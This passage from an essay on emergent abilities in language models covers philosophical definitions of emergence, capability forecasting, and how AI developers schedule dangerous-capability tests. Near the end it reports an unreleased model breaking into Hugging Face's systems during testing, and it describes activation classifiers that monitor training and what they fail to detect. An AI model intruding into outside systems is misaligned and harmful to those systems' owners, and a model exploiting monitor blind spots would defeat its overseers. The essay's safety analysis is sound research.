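The verdicts on GSM8K are relative, but they aren't matters of opinion. In the same way, a passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and anyone can check both statements. The logistic curve fitted to the weak Delphi models misses by 13 points for everyone who tries it, including people who know a better method. O'Brien and colleagues tied their verdicts to a model family, task, scoring rule and prompt, so other researchers can repeat the test.

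Surprise is harder to check because it is a feeling. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), nevertheless made it part of a test for emergence in artificial life, a field that builds systems with lifelike behavior. Their test has three conditions:

- A designer builds the system by specifying how its parts interact locally.
- An observer who fully understands the design describes the system's overall behavior in different terms.
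- The link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

One example from Ronald and colleagues is a 1987 program in which simulated birds follow three rules: avoid crowding neighbors, match their average heading and move toward their average position. The birds form a flock that parts smoothly around obstacles. Researchers at first considered this a clear case of emergence. By 1999, Ronald and colleagues noted, the technique was so common in computer graphics that one could argue the same program no longer passed the test.

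Observers can also disagree when they know the same facts. The roboticist Luc Steels described a robot that followed walls by combining two simpler behaviors, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. He called wall following emergent because describing it requires a category, equal distance from the wall, that the robot doesn't sense. Ronald and colleagues rejected the label because they thought anyone who knew the two behaviors could easily work out the result. Measuring the robot more carefully would not settle the disagreement. Ronald and colleagues also discuss a version of the test in which observers write down their expectations in advance, which is much closer to a forecast that others can check.

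The surprise test detects a missing explanation rather than a failed forecast, so surprise can persist after a system becomes predictable. In *Surprise versus unsurprise* (2001), Ronald and Sipper imagine an engineer who uses simulated evolution to develop a robot that clears litter from office floors. Tests show that it picks up 72% of the items. The engineer can tell the client what to expect but can't explain how the robot does it, and remains amazed. Someone who correctly predicts a language model's score may likewise have no idea how the model solves the problems.

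### Emergence relative to a theory or a model

In 1948, the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that whether a property of a whole is emergent depends on the available theory, what counts as a part, and which facts about the parts are given. The property is emergent if it can't be deduced from those facts using the theory. For example, when a wire connects copper and zinc standing in sulfuric acid, a current flows. Only someone whose theory includes the laws of batteries can predict the current. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects what people know at a given time, so a phenomenon can stop being emergent.

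Their theory corresponds to a forecasting method, and their facts about the parts to a forecaster's evidence. The comparison is imperfect because small models are not parts of larger ones, and a forecast can be good enough without being exact. They also discussed a definition by the philosopher Paul Henle that fits language models better. Under this definition, a phenomenon is emergent if the theories accepted at the time couldn't predict it from data available before it occurred.

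Hempel and Oppenheim saw that such definitions become empty if the facts already contain the answer. If one of hydrogen's known properties is that it forms a transparent liquid with oxygen, the transparency of water can't be emergent. In the same way, a forecast is worthless if the evidence includes the score being forecast. The forecasts by Ruan and colleagues come closer to this problem than most because they used the target model's scores on standard benchmarks, though not its score on the task being forecast.

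Hempel and Oppenheim used germanium as a counterexample to some philosophers' claim that certain properties could not be predicted before anyone had observed them. In 1871, Mendeleev predicted the element's existence and several of its properties from patterns among known elements, 15 years before its discovery.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen and the researcher Peter Cariani developed a similar idea, "emergence relative to a model", where a model is an observer's account of how a system behaves. Bonabeau and Dessalles (1997), in *Detection and emergence*, describe three stages. At first the model predicts the system correctly, then the system departs from the predictions, and finally the observer finds a new model that works. The new model may relate the old variables in a new way or require the observer to measure something new.

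Forecasters of language models have tried both new formulas and new measurements. Broken neural scaling laws fit a new formula to the same scores, while repeated sampling and hints provide measurements that the original scores did not contain. Cariani (2009), in *Strategies for creating new informational primitives in minds and machines*, uses the word "emergent" only when the observer needs new categories or measurements to regain predictability. By this standard, an ability has a better claim to the label if forecasting it required a new measurement rather than only a better formula.

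### What stays the same for every observer

The transition width is the best candidate for a property that does not depend on the observer. Once researchers have specified what to measure and how to combine different training runs, the width has a value whether or not anyone has tested enough models to find it. Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score across runs can jump at a certain model size while the average rises gradually, so the two have different widths. With enough runs, any observer could measure both.

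Variation between seeds is a less convincing candidate for uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. Nobody can tell before training which seeds will succeed, but the seed fixes the random choices of a run, so repeating the run with exactly the same seed, data, software and hardware behavior should give the same model. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, cites an experiment in which changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the result as much as replacing all the starting parameters with new random numbers. A forecaster who can't rerun the training therefore gains little from knowing the seed.

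Watching a run in progress can still help a forecaster. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes separate forecasts for each seed of when small language models would develop induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. The forecasts relied on a change inside the model that precedes the induction heads.

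In simple artificial languages, this warning sign gave no false alarms in ten runs. The researchers then designed a language in which information about the previous token was useful for the task in its own right. In that language, the sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which they had blocked the ability. A combined signal, based on more of the mechanism, gave no false alarms in either setting, and its correlation with the time of emergence was 1.000. These results come from small models and one well-understood mechanism, so other abilities may not have such clear warning signs. But they do show that some differences between seeds become predictable once training is under way.

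The distribution of results across seeds is independent of the forecaster, even if one forecaster can identify the successful runs early and another can't.

The last candidate is the error of the best possible forecaster. This removes differences in skill, but the lowest possible error still depends on the evidence the forecaster has. When some training runs succeed and others fail, a forecaster who knows only the odds can't avoid large errors, but one who can tell from early training whether a run will succeed can do much better.

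The best possible forecasting error is a trivial standard if every kind of evidence is allowed, because the forecaster could train the model and measure its score. Even with limited evidence, the standard makes little sense for a single known result. For example, a method that always answers "25.9%" is exactly right for the largest Delphi model on GSM8K but useless for almost anything else. The best possible error therefore has to be an average over many cases that someone has chosen.

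A workable version would specify a set of tasks and model families and limit the forecaster to, say, 1% of the target model's training compute. The lowest average error that any method could achieve would then be the same for all observers. But finding that error would mean comparing every possible method, and any known method gives only an upper bound on it.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, gives another definition of emergence that doesn't depend on the observer. He calls a system's large-scale behavior weakly emergent if it can be derived from the underlying rules only by simulating the system. Whether a shortcut exists is a formal question, so the answer doesn't depend on what anyone knows. Havlík suggests that neural networks might be similar, in that people could discover their abilities only by training them.

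That may be true of exact results, but forecasters need only approximate ones. The hint-based forecast for GSM8K shows that a useful shortcut exists for at least that score. Where nobody has found a shortcut, it is hard to tell whether none exists or people haven't looked hard enough.

### An ability that became predictable

In 2022, Wei and colleagues labeled several BIG-Bench tasks emergent, including three-digit subtraction. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used results from weaker models to forecast the accuracy of stronger models on four of these tasks. If emergence requires unpredictability, either these tasks stopped being emergent when they became predictable or they were never emergent.

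The problem doesn't arise if "emergent" means only that small models lack the ability and larger ones have it. In that case the tasks were emergent in 2022 and still are, and Snell and colleagues can sensibly title a paper *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. If the word also means "unpredictable", that title is a contradiction. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) takes this view of emergence in general. It calls predicting emergence contradictory because the concept is tied to surprise, and it describes simulation as the only way to find out what will happen.

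The view that the tasks stopped being emergent agrees with Hempel and Oppenheim, and with what Ronald and colleagues concluded about flocking. Its drawback is that an ability can stop being emergent without any change in the models. Some properties can change this way. For example, a woman becomes an aunt when her brother's child is born, although she herself hasn't changed. But it means that "emergent" doesn't describe the models alone. Every list of emergent abilities would need a date, and we couldn't use the label to explain why a model behaves as it does.

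If a forecasting method from 2024 can predict performance on tasks that developers couldn't predict in 2022, one could say that the tasks were never emergent. Whether an ability is emergent would then not change over time, but nobody could confirm that any ability is, because a later method might predict it. The label would also be useless to developers in 2022, who were uncertain about these tasks and couldn't have known about the later method.

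It is better to say what data and method a prediction would use when calling an ability predictable or unpredictable. Researchers could not predict performance on three-digit subtraction in 2022 by extending the flat scores of a few small models, but they could in 2024 from the benchmark scores of dozens of models. The later result doesn't make the earlier claim wrong. Claims written this way are longer and don't give a simple yes-or-no answer.

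Ruan and colleagues had both a new method and new evidence, including data from the Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 families, which didn't exist in mid-2022. They also used their approach to forecast GPT-4's performance on two AI agent benchmarks, using only data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, and programming scores were important for those forecasts. Their success therefore doesn't show that forecasters in 2022 had overlooked something in their data.

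Repeated sampling would be a better test of whether the evidence for a forecast was available at the time. In 2020, OpenAI could have drawn thousands of answers to each arithmetic problem from the smaller GPT-3 models. If the resulting success rates had been enough to forecast the largest model's score, then the evidence was obtainable and only the forecasting method was missing. The evidence needed to forecast an ability can therefore become available before anyone knows how to use it.

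### Objections to a relative definition

A relative definition may seem too easy to satisfy to be useful. Anyone who predicts a score of zero for every task will find a great many abilities unpredictable, so it is almost uninformative to say that an ability is unpredictable for somebody. The computer scientist John Rushby similarly argues in *Emergent Misbehavior* that weak emergence, as Bedau defines it, is relative to current theories and so just reflects ignorance.

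The complaint is fair when nobody names the forecaster, but a failure becomes more informative as the forecaster's methods and evidence improve. If every published method fails even when given results from all public models, the failure tells us something about the state of the art. Even a careful forecaster can fail because of the evidence, for example when all the available scores come from before an abrupt break.

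The label can also be useful because it is temporary. Ronald and Sipper observe that emergence "subsides" as engineers begin to understand a process. They suggest that, until then, the label should prompt companies to review their testing more strictly before they sell a product.

A more fundamental objection is that sharpness and unpredictability have little to do with emergence. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue from the study of complex systems that emergence requires a simpler description at a higher level. For example, physicists can predict how a fluid flows from bulk quantities such as mass and pressure without tracking each molecule. The change from one description to the other doesn't have to be abrupt or surprising.

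For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would look for simplified internal variables that explain its behavior without reference to individual parameters. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- **Scaling:** adding components produces a new internal organization with a simpler description.
- **Criticality:** a rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces such an organization.
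- **Compression:** the model makes use of compressed internal representations.
- **Novel bases:** the model finds a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities.
- **Generalization:** what it learns from one task helps it with different ones.

By this standard, a jump in scores is not enough to show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues compare it to a program that works only after someone adds the last piece of code. Its performance improves suddenly, but nothing has emerged. OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, may be an example of emergence without any change in scale. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious about this example because another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence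 that the network used it to predict moves.

They are right that scores alone can't establish emergence in their sense. But they object to the word, and dropping it would not affect sharpness or unpredictability. The size of a forecast's error, say 40 points, doesn't depend on what happened inside the model. Their standard is also hard to apply at present because, as they acknowledge, no theory predicts which tasks require a new internal organization and which require only a larger model.

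Their standard may also depend on the observer. Bonabeau and Dessalles argue that levels of description depend on what an observer can detect, and that nothing would emerge without observers. The simpler description of a fluid may exist only for the physicist. But researchers can test whether a neural network itself relies on a simplified representation by altering the representation and checking whether the outputs change as expected. The result depends on the network, not on what the researchers expected, so in this respect the standard is less relative to the observer than unpredictability is.

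Havlík also objects to definitions based on scale and surprise, which he calls "too phenomenological" because they ignore internal mechanisms. He imagines a world where people have only ever built large models. Nobody there would have seen the abilities appear with scale, but the abilities would still have causes. His example is a good reason not to treat sharpness or unpredictability as an explanation. Both criteria can still take mechanisms into account, because a forecaster's evidence can include measurements from inside a model, as it did for induction heads.

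Havlík argues that it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability, because nobody can derive the network's behavior from that of its neurons. Most forecasters instead use the overall behavior of small models to predict that of larger ones, much as engineers predict the flow of water without calculating the path of each molecule.

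## What each criterion implies for when to test new models

Developers test large models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. Thorough tests are slow and expensive, so developers have to decide how much a model may improve between tests. Sharpness and unpredictability affect that decision in different ways.

Developers who have forecast a sharp rise at a particular scale can finish their safeguards before training a model that large, and test more often as they approach that scale. A gradual rise that nobody foresaw will show up in regular tests while the ability is still weak, if one of the tests measures it.

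A rise that is both sharp and unforeseen is more dangerous, because it can begin and end between two tests. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz sees the biggest danger of OpenAI's approach as failing to anticipate what is coming just when something discontinuous happens. A steep but continuous rise is also dangerous if the tests are far apart.

### How far a score can climb between tests

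Suppose the score on a test of a dangerous ability follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, with a transition width of one factor of ten in compute. A developer tests after every fourfold increase. If two tests fall at equal distances on either side of the midpoint, the first score will be 21% and the next 79%. Testing at every doubling limits the largest climb to one from 34% to 66%. Other widths and intervals give these worst cases:

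| Increase in compute between tests | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 21% to 79% | 34% to 66% | 42% to 58% |
| Fourfold | 7% to 93% | 21% to 79% | 34% to 66% |
| Sixfold | 3% to 97% | 15% to 85% | 30% to 70% |

With luck, the developer will do better. If one of the tests spaced fourfold apart on the curve with a width of one fell exactly at the midpoint, the scores would be 7, 50 and 93%.

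A developer needs to test at least once after the ability becomes noticeable and before it becomes dangerous. If those points are scores of 10% and 50%, they lie half a transition width apart. For a width of one, that is a 3.2-fold increase in compute, so testing at every fourfold increase could miss the range. A fourfold interval guarantees a test in the range only if the width is at least 1.2. The minimum is 0.6 for a doubling and 1.6 for a sixfold interval. A developer who chooses an interval is therefore assuming a minimum width for an ability that no model may have shown yet, and so has to forecast sharpness as well.

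Forecasts could make up for infrequent tests if they reached as far as the next test. Using finetuning to forecast, Snell and colleagues reported a longest horizon of 4.3 times the compute, which barely covers a fourfold interval between tests. Their horizons on the other three benchmarks were less than fourfold.

The forecasts were also imprecise. Snell and colleagues tolerated an error in loss that can correspond to two to four times the compute, so a forecast they counted as successful could still place the onset after the next test when it came before. A developer can use such forecasts as a reason to test sooner, but they aren't reliable enough to justify skipping a test.

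### Intervals in the early frameworks

Anthropic announced its first testing interval in September 2023, in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). It promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

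Effective compute treats better training methods as if they were extra compute. If a new method lets a developer reach the same loss with half the arithmetic, a run that uses the new method and the same amount of arithmetic as before has twice the effective compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through measures of capability such as loss on a test set.

In its framework published that December, OpenAI promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training runs, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The three companies' compute intervals thus ranged from twofold to sixfold, and on a curve with a width of one, the largest possible rise between tests ranged from 32 to 69 points.

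Two of the companies also planned to make forecasts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) included forecasting how risks would develop, to give the company lead time on safety and security measures. Anthropic planned to forecast a model's abilities internally before each training run, including the chance that it would reach the next danger level. These forecasts informed executives and the board but did not bind the company. Frequent tests can't replace forecasts, because a test that detects a dangerous ability leaves no time to build safeguards that take months.

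OpenAI also planned to look continually for "unknown unknowns", or categories of risk that it was not yet tracking. Testing more often for known risks doesn't help find these.

### Safety buffers depend on forecasts

Anthropic gave practical reasons for not testing more often: developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests probably require fine-tuning. To reduce the risk of overshooting a danger level, it designed its tests to give an early warning, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning and the dangerous ability.

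The buffer was larger than the interval so that training could continue during the tests. Suppose a model falls just short of the warning level at one test. By the next test, it has four times the effective compute and should have passed the warning level, but its compute would still have to grow by another factor of 1.5 for it to become dangerous.

Whether this works depends on where the warning level is on the curve. If a score of 50% counts as dangerous and the transition width is one, a sixfold compute buffer requires a warning at about 3%. If the width is 0.5, the warning has to come at about 0.1%, where a model would fail every question on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. A developer can use easier tasks for the warning instead, but then has to forecast how much more compute a model needs to succeed on the dangerous tasks than on the easy ones. If the forecast is wrong,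 the buffer will be too small or too large.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024 for much the same reason. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. The company replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect its models' abilities. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a positive case that a model was far enough from each danger level.

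That revision kept the fourfold interval but changed the three-month interval to six months of accumulated improvements after pretraining. Anthropic had found that quarterly deadlines led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive tests and better methods. This is a serious argument against simply shortening the interval. Testing at every doubling requires twice as many rounds as testing at every fourfold increase, and a weak test that misses an ability will miss it again in the next round.

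As a partial solution, Anthropic's original policy was to run a cheap multiple-choice test first, and the expensive tests only if the model did well on it. This saves money, but it gives early warning only if scores on the cheap test rise before the dangerous ability appears.

### From compute to the calendar

Anthropic's policy in force in late 2026 does not set testing intervals by compute. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest version on December 2. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with test results for all its public models and certain internal ones. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed.

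Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The company can hardly determine this without testing the model first. These rules set deadlines for publication and don't limit how much a model may improve between tests.

The amount of progress made in a given number of months also varies. To explain a doubling in the speed of AI progress, Anthropic starts with the example of a year in which compute triples and training methods become three times as efficient. Effective compute then grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. At double speed, it grows 81-fold in a year, or ninefold in six months. On a curve with a width of one, the largest rise between half-yearly tests would be from 26% to 74% at the original speed and from 11% to 89% at double speed. Testing at fixed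 time intervals therefore gives the least protection when progress accelerates, whereas testing after each set increase in effective compute would make tests more frequent.

Anthropic is still concerned about sudden changes. The section on misaligned models in its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

OpenAI moved away from using compute to decide when to test for a different reason. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so the company can release better models more often. OpenAI therefore wanted tests it could run at a faster pace, with periodic deeper studies to check that those tests worked. The framework calls for testing during development and before deployment, and for measuring the most closely tracked abilities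 at each deployment it covers.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, after concluding that it "cannot rule out" that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level for hacking. On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. This sequence shows why developers need time between a warning and a final verdict. The change of level is not evidence that hacking ability rose sharply, because a model that improves gradually will also cross a fixed line eventually.

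Another incident that summer was a clearer failure of prediction. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had relied on a forecast that was too low to decide what to monitor, so it also lost a chance to catch the problem early.

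OpenAI responded by requiring close monitoring of all reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on models at least as capable as Sol. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about 20% more compute. It leaves almost no gap between observations, but the classifiers can only detect activity they were trained to recognize, and a model may have abilities it doesn't use during a given run.

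### Improvements that compute does not measure

Scheduling tests by training compute works only if dangerous abilities grow with that compute. Models can also improve without getting larger, through further training after pretraining, better tools, or more computation during use.

Post-training can cost much less than pretraining, so in 2023 Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if techniques such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets the model use tools could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost. Anthropic also warned that tests partway through training might underestimate a model that had not yet gone through the later stages, and that a model trained to refuse harmful requests might fail a test despite having the ability.

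Effective compute in principle includes better fine-tuning methods, but estimates of it depend on what the developer measures. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns after pretraining. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a rule requiring tests only when that loss fell would have triggered few tests in those years.

Using more computation when running a model can improve its results as much as using a bigger model. Suppose a model breaks into a system on 5% of its attempts, the attempts are independent, and an attacker can tell when one succeeds. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64%. On the logistic curve with a width of one, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 64% would take 6.3 times the training compute, more than any of the three early intervals. The attacker, however,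 would be using the same model the developer already tested. A developer can allow for this by testing with as many attempts as a determined attacker could afford, although falling prices may later make that number too low.

Calendar intervals catch some of these improvements because they trigger new tests even when no larger model exists. For this reason, the early Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks combined them with compute intervals. A better rule would require a test after a set increase in effective compute, a set period of time, or a major change in post-training, tools or the computation available to users, whichever comes first.

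Changing when models are tested doesn't help once the test is too easy. On a logistic curve with a width of one, a model that scores 98% gains less than two points from another fourfold increase in compute. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". The company was therefore less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model. Once scores stop changing, evaluators can't use them to detect a sharp rise in ability, and forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

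Evaluators then have to use their judgment in place of the missing scores, and experts can disagree even with good access to the evidence. METR used extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.
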